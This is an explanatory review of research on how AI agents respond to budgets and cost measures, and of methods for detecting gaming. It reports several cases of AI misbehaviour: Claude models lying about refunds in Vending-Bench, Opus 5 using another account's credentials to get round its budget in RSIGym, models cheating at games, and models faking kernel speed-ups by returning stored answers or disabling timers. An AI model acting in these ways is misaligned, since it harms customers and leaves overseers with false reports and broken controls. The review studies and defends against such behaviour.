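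This is a proposed test, and a hoarding habit learned in training might persist through both changes. Where agents share a budget, one would also need evidence that another agent needed the money and would have used it well. Underspending alone is weak evidence of hoarding. In tests by Wu and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4 rarely bought the research it needed, but the tests varied only the limit, not the value of leftover budget.

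### The Energy Society

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a small simulated economy in which agents could hoard. Five small open models take part in each run, which lasts up to 30 rounds. Each agent starts with a supply of energy, pays for every token it writes, and shuts down if its energy reaches zero. Only a donation from another agent can restart it. The energy cost of a model call is

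C = k × T × S^α

T is the number of tokens written, including reasoning, and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. The constant k is 0.015, and the exponent α, which sets how steeply the cost rises with model size, is normally 0.5. The cost of 1,000 tokens is 0.015 × 1,000 × √4 = 30 units for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.015 × 1,000 × √9 = 45 units for a 9-billion-parameter model.

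In each round, the agents recommend actions to one another. Each then decides independently whether to attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle for 10 units. A round normally has 12 jobs, all multiple-choice questions, with rewards of 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same job split the reward.

The researchers told each agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive version and the total energy of all the agents in the cooperative version. They ran each version five times, with the same five random seeds.

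In the competitive version, accumulating energy is the task, so a large balance can't count as hoarding. The cooperative version could reveal hoarding at the expense of others, but the agents there tended to give energy away.

| Model | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative | Energy earned per unit spent, competitive | Share of actions that were donations, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
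| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0% |

No model donated in the competitive version of the main experiment. In the cooperative version, Qwen3-8B received 28 donations over the five runs, Qwen3.5-9B received 31, and no other model received more than three. The donations kept these two larger models active for longer, but Gemma4-E4B now shut down at least once in 40% of runs and Qwen3.5-4B in 20%.

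These gifts probably reduced the total the agents were supposed to maximise. At the competitive rate of 0.38, a gift of 100 units to Qwen3.5-9B would bring back about 38. Refusing to donate would have been prudent, so an observer would have been wrong to treat every refusal as hoarding.

Hansen and colleagues appear to count donated energy as spending twice, once when the donor gives it away and again when the recipient uses it, though they don't count it as the recipient's income. This would exaggerate the drop in efficiency under cooperation, where no model earned more than it spent.

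A second experiment set α to zero, so every model spent 15 units per thousand tokens. No agent shut down and none donated, which suggests the agents donated to rescue others rather than to share wealth.

The same experiment allows a rough test of whether agents used fewer tokens when the token price was higher. Token use per round can be estimated by dividing the energy each model spent by its token price. By this estimate, Qwen3.5-9B used about 10,000 tokens per round in the competitive baseline and about 10,200 after its price fell by two-thirds. Token use by each of the other models changed by less than 6%. The agents' instructions included the price, but there is no sign that a higher price made them write less.

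The agents with energy to spare also kept working. In the competitive baseline, the three smallest models attempted jobs in 99% to 100% of their actions. The two models that kept running out of energy idled most, in 10% and 14% of their actions. Halving the number of jobs didn't consistently lead agents to save energy either, and Gemma4-E4B still spent 24% of its actions in the cooperative setting on donations.

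An agent might instead protect its balance by choosing safer jobs. Agents chose hard jobs more often under the cooperative goal than the competitive one in every experiment except the baseline, where the share fell from 38.1% under competition to 36.1% under cooperation. Across all six experiments, cooperation raised the hard-job share by 4.0, 18.1 and 7.1 percentage points for the three smallest models and lowered it by 8.4 and 7.3 points for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Much of the agents' caution seems to come from experience. When the researchers removed the agents' memory of earlier rounds, hard jobs rose to 56.6% of attempts under competition and 58.3% under cooperation.

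Agents showed self-interest most clearly in their recommendations. Competitive agents more often advised several others to take the same job while choosing a different one for themselves. Because successful agents split the reward, this could reduce the others' income with little effect on the adviser's. Some agents also asked for donations, which can be reasonable when everyone shares a goal but is harder to defend when each agent works for itself. Discussion still helped overall. Without it, agents chose the same job 21.0 times per run instead of 12.8 under competition, and 21.4 times instead of 8.6 under cooperation.

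Agents rarely harmed each other openly. In one variant, an agent could spend 10 units and give up its turn to make a job worthless. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, all under competition. These four acts made up 8% of its actions. Sabotage destroys a possible reward without giving it to the saboteur, so it isn't an indirect transfer.

The Energy Society therefore made hoarding possible, but Hansen and colleagues didn't measure it, and the behaviour they report looks more like excessive generosity. The results also come from small models, with five runs per setting, and differed widely between runs. A better test would make the agents that need donations efficient, so that giving raises the group's total, and would vary whether final balances count.

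### How a cost leaves the measured figure

A cost figure covers only certain resources and accounts, so an agent can lower it without reducing the total across every account. Only a reduction in that total is a real saving. If the research agent moves 2 dollars' worth of searches to another team's account, its own cost might fall from 6 dollars to 4 while the company still pays 6. If it combines ten searches into one request, the request count falls by nine, but the search provider may still charge for ten searches.

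Developers sometimes move costs openly and for good reasons. Two such designs show how much a figure can depend on what it includes.

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 to work within budgets. The agent saw its total budget in its instructions and its remaining balance after every turn. Most of the tests used AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps by writing Python code, and a single step can contain several calls to the apps' programming interfaces (APIs).

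The researchers trained separate agents for budgets in steps, API calls and tokens. A step is one turn by the model, however many API calls its code makes, and thinking tokens count only when the budget is in tokens. In the instructions for step budgets, the researchers explain this and tell the agent to put independent calls into one block of code.

Three of the larger agents trained on budget rewards made around 1.9 API calls per step when they had a budget of 10 steps, so a 10-step run would contain about 19 calls. With a budget of 32 steps, they made 1.5 to 1.6 calls per step. An agent with the same instructions but no budget in its reward made about one call per step.

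Grouping calls into one turn is a legitimate way to use a step budget, and it can save money because each turn sends the agent's history to the model again. But it saves nothing if the provider charges by the call. It also makes the agent choose later actions before seeing the results of earlier ones. In BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where Lamb and colleagues also tested agents, one unrecognised move cancels every move in the group but still uses up the turn.

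The reward affects whether an agent spends its budget well or stops short of it. Lamb and colleagues compared ten budget-based rewards and highlighted three. All three pay 1 for success within budget and 0 for failure within it. Beyond the budget, with R as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and c as spending divided by the budget, they pay:

- Gate-Neg: −1
- Sigmoid-Gate: R + 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)
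- Dual: R − 0.5 × min(c − 1, 1) − Λ

Λ is a charge that training adjusts for each budget. It rises when agents overspend in more than 5% of runs and can't exceed 0.5. The table shows the three rewards for a budget of 10 steps, with Λ at its maximum.

| Result | Gate-Neg | Sigmoid-Gate | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 10 steps or fewer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Failure in 10 steps or fewer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
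| Success in 15 steps | −1.00 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Failure in 15 steps | −1.00 | −0.46 | −0.75 |

These rewards give the agent no direct reason to hoard budget, since success in three steps scores the same as success in ten. But under Gate-Neg, giving up within budget scores higher than succeeding just beyond it, so an agent may stop early near the limit. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this kind of hesitation is one reason for Gate-Neg's lower success. Its rate of success within budget was on average 6.00 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.82 for Sigmoid-Gate and 2.92 for Dual.

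The Gate-Neg reward generally kept agents within budget most often, while Sigmoid-Gate most often had the highest success rate at a given budget. Before this training, the larger model exceeded its budget in more than half of its runs across the range of token limits, even though it could see its balance. Training reduced overspending, but no reward eliminated it.

When agents trained with Gate-Neg overspent, the excess was usually fairly small, even though one extra step is penalized as much as ten. Most of the comparisons are based on a single training run. When the researchers repeated the training for another of the ten rewards, success rates at intermediate budgets differed by around ten percentage points between runs, so small gaps between methods may be due to chance.

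*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) moved costs from an expensive model to a cheaper one. The expensive model, GPT-6.1-Sol, stayed in charge of each task and delegated searching, reading and testing to a smaller model on local hardware. The headline figure includes only the expensive model's cost. For the coding tasks, the paper also gives a cost that includes the smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B-FP8, at a commercial provider's price.

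| Coding tasks | Solved alone / with delegation | Cost alone | Expensive model's cost with delegation | Total cost with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | 46 / 46 | $0.244 | $0.108 (44%) | $0.139 (57%) |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 / 63 | $0.617 | $0.227 (37%) | $0.266 (43%) |
| DeepSWE (50) | 29 / 29 | $2.110 | $0.704 (33%) | $0.806 (38%) |

The costs are per task. The smaller model's cost offsets a larger share of the saving on short tasks. It cancels out nearly a quarter of the headline saving on SWE-bench Verified and about 7% on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks.

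Part of the saving didn't depend on moving work to a cheaper model. When Gu and Lin gave GPT-6.1-Sol the delegation instructions but ran the delegated work on GPT-6.1-Sol too, the cost on DeepSWE fell to 60% of the original. This figure counts every call to the model, so it is a real reduction. Moving the delegated work to the smaller model cut the expensive model's bill by a further 27 percentage points.

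The effect on total cost is less clear for search. The system answered 663 of 694 questions correctly with or without delegation, but delegation cut the expensive model's cost to 41% of what it had been. The expensive model's calls fell from 8.2 to 4.2 per question, while the smaller model made 194.2 calls per question. Gu and Lin couldn't price the smaller model's calls because their search logs didn't keep token counts for each call. They also give no total cost for the 2-billion-parameter model they tested on coding, because no provider sells access to it.

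Delegation also increased the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38, and the short tasks took about twice as long. Delegent is therefore cheaper but slower, which may suit overnight jobs better than interactive work. Gu and Lin designed the transfer and reported it, so the system isn't gaming anything. But if a developer rewarded an agent only for a low bill on the expensive model, the agent could delegate work even when doing so cost more overall.

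Such transfers can be hard to see in ordinary agent software. In *The Harness Effect*, Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system in which subagents read long documents separately and a cheaper model summarises the history outside the main loop. They judge from public documentation that none of six other widely used systems accounts for costs per task. An operator without per-task costs would have to reconcile several accounts to find the total. Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues work for Writer, which sells the system they favour, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

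### Refunds that customers didn't receive

Vending-Bench provides evidence of agents saving money at other people's expense. Andon Labs, which runs the test, gives an AI model 500 dollars and a simulated year to manage a vending-machine business. TechFeed reports that the final bank balance alone determines the score. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent also pays 100 dollars per million tokens it writes, and its instructions emphasise profit. Refunds lower the balance, so an agent that withholds one scores higher and leaves the customer with the loss.

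In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all lied about paying refunds. Inc. describes a case in which Opus 4.6 offered a customer $3.50 and then changed its mind. In its review of its year, quoted by Claude World, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and claimed to have saved hundreds of dollars.

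Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017, so a saving in the hundreds of dollars would be at most about an eighth of its balance. The model estimated that saving itself, and measuring it properly would require a record of which customers were entitled to refunds and which received them.

These runs fit the definition of indirect transfer because the agent improved its balance by leaving customers with a cost that the business owed. Whether this also counts as gaming depends partly on what the operator wanted from the balance. If the operator wanted an honest, profitable business, withholding refunds would defeat the balance's purpose. To test whether the balance caused the behaviour, one could pay refunds from a separate account that didn't affect it and see whether the agent still withheld them.

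Deception varied among later Claude models. Of the deceptive practices that Andon Labs had found in the earlier models, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less often. It also performed worse, though not necessarily because it was more honest. At its highest effort setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its history more than twice as often, which may have hurt its results. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that deceptive negotiation returned. Fable 5, for example, tried to reduce a cost by falsely telling a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, rather than by refusing to pay.

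TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It links this to a record average balance of $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to five runs in which Opus 5 operated alone. In a separate contest against other models, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000. The record balance therefore can't show how much the model gained by ignoring customers.

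### Credit and property in older systems

Programs gamed their internal accounting before language models existed. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that searched for useful concepts and for new rules to guide its own search. Each rule had a numerical worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. One rule reached almost the highest possible worth by adding its name to the list of discoverers for valuable findings that other rules had made. It gained credit without doing the work, much as an agent might shift a cost to others without reducing it. Lenat eventually put part of the program's code where the rules couldn't change it.

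In the late 1990s, Eric Baum designed an artificial economy, the Hayek machine, to make this kind of free riding unprofitable. Small programs bid for the right to act on a problem. The winner paid the previous owner of that right, made its changes and sold the right to the next bidder. A program that paid 50 units, made useful progress and sold for 60 would keep 10, while one that did nothing useful could expect no such gain.

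Baum relied on two rules. Money was conserved, so a payment to one program had to come from another, and new money entered only as a reward from outside. Under the second rule, property rights, only the current owner could act and collect the proceeds, so a program couldn't write its name beside another program's success, as Eurisko's rule had done.

A rule that money must be conserved wouldn't have been enough to protect the vending-machine customers, because withholding a refund doesn't create money. They would also have needed an enforceable right to their refunds, for example through software that deducted valid refunds automatically. Neither of Baum's rules limits how much of its earnings a program can keep, so the rules do more to prevent indirect transfers than to prevent hoarding.

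## Do agents get round the budget or falsify the measured cost?

The vending-machine agents kept their balances high by making customers bear a cost. An agent can also get round its budget by using resources the budget doesn't cover, or create a false record of what its work costs. The evidence of agents getting round a budget this way comes mainly from a single run. There is much more evidence of false records, because several research groups have caught models writing code that only appeared to run fast.

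### An account outside the budget

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where an AI agent does research to improve another model. The agent buys training, data generation, evaluation and computing from five services, usually with a budget of $500 per run. Each service checks the agent's permissions and remaining balance before doing any work, and a ledger records every cost. The agent can look up its balance at any time.

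In one run, Claude Opus 5 got round this budget. The researchers paid for the agent's own model calls from a separate account, but the agent could access that account's credentials. Soon after the run began, Opus 5 found them and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It also compared its balance before and after the requests and found no change.

A separate monitoring agent reported the requests to the researchers, who stopped the run. By then, Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests outside the budget, using about 102,000 tokens, worth $0.06 at list prices. It hadn't submitted any results, and the researchers excluded the run from their analysis.

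The budget controls covered purchases from the five services but not the second account, so keeping the two apart depended on the agent's restraint. The environment did enforce some other limits. In a run without internet access, for example, Opus 5 tried to direct an evaluation job to a server that would record the incoming requests, but the network rules blocked the attempt. A developer could close the budget gap by keeping the second account's credentials outside the agent's workspace and accepting requests only for the agent's own model.

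The requests also broke the rule that the agent could buy data only from Opus 5, so it may have been looking for help from other models rather than trying to save money. Its balance checks suggest that it was testing whether the requests cost anything, but there was no comparison run without a budget, so it is unclear whether the limit prompted the requests.

A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. The requests came early in the run and would have used about 0.01% of the budget. In the main experiment, the six research agents spent between 6.5% and 83.3% of their total allocations. None of the four runs with a larger $1,000 budget used all of it.

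This is also only one run. The published results cover 41 other runs, 13 of them by Opus 5, and Meng and colleagues describe no other case of an agent getting round the budget. The incident shows that a frontier agent can get round a budget during an ordinary research task, but one case is too few to estimate how often this happens.

### When honest help costs more

In a two-week project for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Gerson and Aditya tested whether models cheat more when honest help becomes more expensive. A model with access to a command line played against a strong computer opponent at chess and at tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins.

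The model earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. It could buy a hint that revealed the best next move, at a price the researchers varied. It could also cheat by tampering with the game. Before the scored game, it read the game's code, which revealed possible exploits, and lost a practice game, which showed that the opponent was hard to beat.

The researchers summarised the results with the hint-hack ratio:

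hint-hack ratio = runs with a hint / (runs with a hint + runs with an attempt to cheat)

If a model both took a hint and tried to cheat in one run, only the first action counted. A ratio of 1 means that the model took hints and never tried to cheat, and a ratio of 0 means the opposite. The ratio excludes runs with neither, so two hints and two attempts to cheat give the same ratio as ten of each.

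The researchers ran each game 20 times at each price. As the price rose, GPT-5, o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro shifted from taking hints to cheating, and the ratio fell in a roughly straight line in both games. GPT-5 favoured hints most, and Gemini 3 Pro cheating. When a hint cost 11 points, winning with one scored −1, the same as losing, and these three models almost never took it. But o3-mini and two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, still often bought hints at that price, so their choices didn't follow the score.

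A model that cared only about points would cheat whatever a hint cost, because winning by cheating keeps all 10 points. Gerson and Aditya point this out and don't know why the models bought hints when the price was low. The models may be willing to give up some points to avoid cheating. A model willing to give up 4 points would buy a single hint for 3 points but cheat when the hint cost 5.

A fixed charge would produce a sudden switch at one price, so the gradual decline suggests that the price at which the model switched varied between runs. That price would also depend on how many hints the model expected to need, since two hints at 5 points each use up the whole value of a win.

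Factors other than price also affected cheating. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more after losing the practice game than after winning it. Just telling o3 that it had lost made little difference. In the few o3 runs that the researchers replayed from intermediate points, an early, failed attempt to read the opponent's code also made cheating more likely, even though the model learned nothing from the attempt.

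These results are preliminary. They come from two games and from models that their developers have since replaced. Even if all 20 runs at a given price ended in a hint or an attempt to cheat, a measured ratio of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.7. The instructions also told the model to "set the record" for the highest score, which may have encouraged cheating.

### Code that only looks fast

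Running time is a cost that developers often ask models to reduce. Many of the reported problems involve GPU kernels, which are small programs that perform calculations on graphics processors. A test program checks a new kernel's output and compares its running time with that of a reference version:

speed-up = reference time / new kernel's time

A kernel that takes 2 milliseconds when the reference takes 6 has a speed-up of 3. This figure can be misleading if the timer misses some of the work, if the kernel skips work but still passes the correctness check, or if the reference is needlessly slow. A slow reference is a flaw in the comparison that can inflate the speed-up without any gaming by the model.

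METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a kernel that combined the first two faults. METR, which evaluates AI models, had asked o3 to write a fast kernel. o3's code found the correct answer that the grader had already computed, and returned that answer instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish. The kernel appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

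In another test, METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. That plan therefore probably didn't come from misunderstanding the task. People were much less likely to cheat in these ways, even when paid for high scores, although on rare occasions they started their clocks late.

In a more public example, the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed in February 2025 that its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes and improves kernels, could make code run 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), an outside reader examined some of the kernels and found that they cheated the evaluation. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA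 Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana (2025) later ran a newer version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing problems. Some kernels gained false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting weaknesses in the tasks.

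Training can teach a model to exploit a faulty timer. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with execution speed as the reward. The model learned to move work into separate GPU queues that the timer didn't measure. The calculation ran no faster, but the reported speed-up was 18-fold.

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents produced kernels that stored the answer from the first run and returned it in later ones. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, asked for a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero, had written one that returned its input unchanged. The test contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed, with a 374-fold speed-up.

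The table compares reported speed-ups with corrected ones where the researchers give both, along with their repairs.

| Source | Reported speed-up | Corrected speed-up | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues, average | 3.13 | 1.49 | Exclude flawed tasks; vary the inputs and use several timing methods |
| Li and colleagues, one exploit | 18 | No real gain | Make the reward more robust and add restrictions to the instructions |
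| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5's average | 1.43 | 0.88 | Use a faster reference and hidden test inputs |
| *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, some early runs | Over 1,000 | Not given | Add rules against gaming to every agent's instructions |

The corrected figures aren't directly comparable. Lange and colleagues removed tasks with known loopholes, so their lower average covers fewer tasks. Zhang and colleagues kept almost all the tasks but changed how they measured the kernels. A corrected figure of 0.88 means GPT-5.5's kernels were slower on average than the reference.

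Most of the drop for GPT-5.5 came from the faster reference. The original reference left a standard hardware acceleration setting off, so a kernel could look fast just by using that setting. On tasks that combine several operations, turning the setting on for the reference lowered GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and hidden tests lowered it further to 0.85.

Gaming mattered more on simpler tasks. For single operations, hidden tests lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference then lowered it to 0.90. The models in these results wrote each kernel in one attempt and could not test or revise it. An agent that can experiment with the test has more chances to find its weaknesses.

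A few false results can also distort an average. If 99 kernels are exactly as fast as their references and one has a false speed-up of 374 times, the mean speed-up is 4.73 and the median is 1. The geometric mean, which Zhang and colleagues use, multiplies the 100 values and takes the 100th root, which gives about 1.06.

However, a large speed-up can be real. One kernel in *CUDA-L1* ran 64 times faster than the reference, which did a full matrix multiplication even though one of the matrices was zero everywhere off its diagonal. The new kernel got the same result by scaling each row of the other matrix. Such gains may help explain why the model's average speed-up across KernelBench is 3.12 times but its median is 1.42.

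### Repairing the stopwatch

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had to repair their test program when they ran kernel-writing agents at NVIDIA. They flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. Some hid work from the timer, some reused stored results, and others changed the timing functions or used less precise arithmetic than the task required.

The repaired program gives each timed run fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses, which makes stored answers harder to reuse. It also checks whether a kernel has altered the timing functions, and waits for hidden work to finish. An AI model reviews the code, and people check any kernel that might become a new baseline. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for another type of processor, similarly credits speed only when it detects the submitted kernel running on that processor.

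NVIDIA's test also calculates a minimum running time from the hardware's limits:

minimum time = the larger of (operations / operations per second) and (bytes moved / bytes per second)

For one kernel, this gives a minimum of 0.06 milliseconds, so a reported time of 0.01 would trigger a review. The calculation can be wrong, for instance if it ignores a legitimate shortcut that patterns in the data allow. The check also misses false times above the minimum. A kernel that takes 1 millisecond but appears to take 0.1 would pass.

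These protections have drawbacks. NVIDIA's program bans parallel queues to stop kernels from hiding work, but some legitimate code uses them. Published results also need to be checked again after a test improves. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000, but first reviewed the archive's fastest kernel for each of 59 problems. If that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, it was rejected and the next fastest was tried.

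It is unclear how much instructions help. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* calls its rules against gaming necessary but doesn't compare rates of gaming with and without them. METR tested instructions more directly, on a task where o3 often cheated. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference. The model still planned to cheat in most of the 20 runs with each instruction.

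### Do tight budgets cause this behaviour?

The hint experiment is the most direct evidence that cost can affect cheating, because the researchers changed the price of hints while keeping the game the same. As the price rose, the models took fewer hints and cheated more. But the price seems to influence an existing tendency to cheat rather than create one. When the researchers removed hints from tic-tac-toe, cheating rates were close to either 0% or 100%, so the models could already cheat and were sometimes willing to.

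The evidence from *RSIGym* can't settle the question, because Opus 5 had plenty of money left and the researchers saw the behaviour only once. They reran some tasks with twice the budget to see how performance changed, not how often agents broke the rules.

The studies of false speed-ups didn't vary a spending limit. In *CUDA-L1*, the reward for speed probably taught the model to exploit the timer, since the exploit appeared while the model was training on that reward. In METR's tests, o3's scores had no effect on its training, so METR suspects that o3 learned to cheat in earlier training.

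Access to the scoring code may affect how often an agent cheats as much as its target does. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where o3 could read the whole scoring function. Seeing the code may have made exploits easier to find or prompted o3 to look for them. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software that ran the agent was different. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that the most hackable of these tasks asks the agent to reduce a training script's running time.

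Agents can cheat even when the target is achievable. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that frontier models exploited the evaluation on difficult but realistic tasks that asked them to speed up existing software.

Running the same task at several budgets could help show whether a tight budget leads the agent to cheat or whether it would cheat anyway. The agent would need the same opportunity to cheat each time, every budget would have to be large enough for the honest solution, and one would have to be too large to exhaust. If the agent cheats equally often at every budget, scarcity isn't the cause. When the budget is too small for the honest solution, as with the 11-point hint, the agent can't get a good score honestly. An operator can reduce the pressure to cheat by giving credit for an accurate report that the budget is too small.

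## Which measurements and tests can reveal gaming?

An operator can test for gaming with four methods that use only spending records, results and changes in behaviour. None of them requires reading the agent's reasoning, which the provider may hide and which may not match what the agent did.

| Method | Can catch | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile the agent's figures with a full ledger | Indirect transfer, false spending records | Skipped work, and waste that the ledger records correctly | Access to every account that might pay for the task |
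| Compare cost with independently checked quality | Skipped reasoning, padding, false speed-ups | Flaws in any aspect of quality that nobody checks | Checking answers, often by hand |
| Run a budget sweep | Shortcuts that depend on a visible price or limit, including some hoarding | Habits that persist at every budget | A full set of runs at each budget |
| Remove or replace single actions | Low-value actions, padded tool use | Actions that are useful only occasionally | Many repeat runs |

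### Reconciling the agent's figures with a ledger

If the battery research agent charges $2 of searches to another team, its report and its own account can still agree, so comparing them won't reveal the charge. The operator can find the missing $2 only by adding up every charge for the task, including those from subagents and other accounts. In the RSIGym run where Claude Opus 5 used a second account, for example, the budget ledger correctly showed no change.

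Each charge therefore needs a label that links it to a task. The software that supplies the resource should attach the label, because an agent that labels its own charges could assign them to someone else's task. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems to solve with one shared budget. In the version with tools, the software counted the agent's actions and enforced the total, but the agent had to declare which problem it was working on. A false declaration would change the recorded split between problems without affecting the total. The benchmark didn't reward false declarations, but a company that charged each project separately would give agents a reason to make them.

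Some agent software doesn't record priced actions at all. Wu and colleagues tested seven agents on EcoAgent-Bench, their set of 304 tasks with priced tools. Three agents called those tools directly, and the other four worked in a folder of files using Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. For these four, the researchers could only estimate effort after each run:

effort = 10 + 0.5 × seconds + 10 × files changed + 5 × files created

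A 40-second run that changes one file gets an estimated effort score of 40, whether or not the agent requested expensive research. The score therefore can't show whether the four agents spent sensibly, even though they succeeded on 53.9% to 65.1% of tasks, compared with at most 24.0% for the other three. The researchers draw conclusions about cost only from the agents whose actions they could price.

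A complete ledger can still contain errors. If a provider bills for hidden reasoning tokens, the operator may have to rely on the provider's count, and an audit of that count checks the provider rather than the agent. Mismatches can also have innocent causes, such as late charges or charges for failed calls. Once the accounts are connected, reconciliation adds little to the cost of a run.

### Comparing cost with checked quality

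The operator has to check the result itself to find skipped work. If the research agent invents its findings for four of the twelve suppliers, checking three suppliers at random would expose at least one invented finding 75% of the time, and checking six would do so 97% of the time. A small sample will usually catch extensive invention, but it would often miss a single invented entry.

The tasks should also include some that justify spending and some that don't. Wu and colleagues compared the agents that called tools directly with four simple scripts. The scripts could read the correct answer once they reached a step that would reveal it, so their results test the benchmark's design rather than their ability to answer questions. To succeed, a run had to produce the correct answer, access the relevant evidence and stay within the budget.

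| Script or agent | All 304 tasks | 222 tasks in groups that often need more spending | 82 tasks that reward saving | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always buys research | 76.3% | 100% | 12% | 335 |
| Script that always takes the cheap route | 26.6% | 24% | 34% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet | 24.0% | 30% | 7% | 207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 22% | 6% | 268 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4% | 5% | 97 |

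The script that always buys research scores best overall because most tasks are in the first group. Wu and colleagues expose such one-sided policies by also reporting the lower of the two group scores, which is 12% for that script. GPT-5.4 has a low average cost, but its cost per success is roughly 2,500 units, compared with about 1,500 for Gemini and 900 for Sonnet.

Success and cost still need to be checked separately when one score combines them. Wu and colleagues also subtract λ × (average cost / 441) from the success rate, where 441 is the average cost of the most expensive script. GPT-5.4 scores higher than Sonnet once λ exceeds about 0.81. At that point both score about −0.14, which is lower than the 0 an agent would get by doing nothing.

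Low quality at low cost isn't necessarily gaming. On the 294 tasks that had an answer, GPT-5.4 reported insufficient evidence 47% of the time and Gemini 59%. In these cases the agents gave up too early, but they didn't claim to have found an answer. GPT-5.4's guesses on easy questions are more suspicious, because it presented answers that the evidence didn't support. To call those guesses gaming, the operator would still need to show that the price caused them.

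Quality checks also have gaps. The evidence check in EcoAgent-Bench confirms that an agent opened a source, but often doesn't confirm that the source supported the answer, so an agent could pass it by opening a document and then guessing. In a sample of 96 answers, the automatic grader also accepted eight that a human reviewer rejected, and it rejected none that the reviewer accepted.

An agent that has learned the peculiarities of one test may pass it without doing the underlying work. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, recommends keeping a set of tasks whose results the operator verifies but never uses to decide what resources the agent gets. If the agent does much worse on these held-out tasks than on the usual ones, it may have adapted to the usual test. The held-out tasks lose their value if developers keep adjusting the agent to improve its results on them.

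### Changing the budget

A budget sweep tests whether the agent's behaviour depends on the cost signal. Evaluators can usefully compare what the agent does at each budget with how it describes the result.

| As the budget gets tighter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent drops steps, and quality holds | A real saving |
| It drops needed steps and admits that the work is incomplete | A limit that is too low, or caution about spending |
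| It drops needed steps but presents the work as complete | Gaming |
| Its behaviour doesn't change | It ignores the budget, or training has left a fixed habit |
| It exceeds the limit | Poor control of spending |

Some limits should be below the cost of the honest solution and some above it, as in the EcoAgent-Bench sweep. In that sweep, GPT-5.4 went from never buying the necessary research to buying it in only three of 115 runs, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

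GPT-5.4 also made no tool calls in 64% to 79% of these runs. A lack of budget can't explain this, because even the lowest limit would have covered several local searches at 18 units each. Wu and colleagues conclude that staying within a budget is different from using it to make decisions.

A sweep on only one kind of task can miss part of how a model responds to the limit. On 72 questions that cheap evidence could answer, GPT-5.4's average spending rose from 34 to 90 units as the limit rose from 90 to 480. So the model was responding to the limit in some way, though it never bought the expensive research on these questions either.

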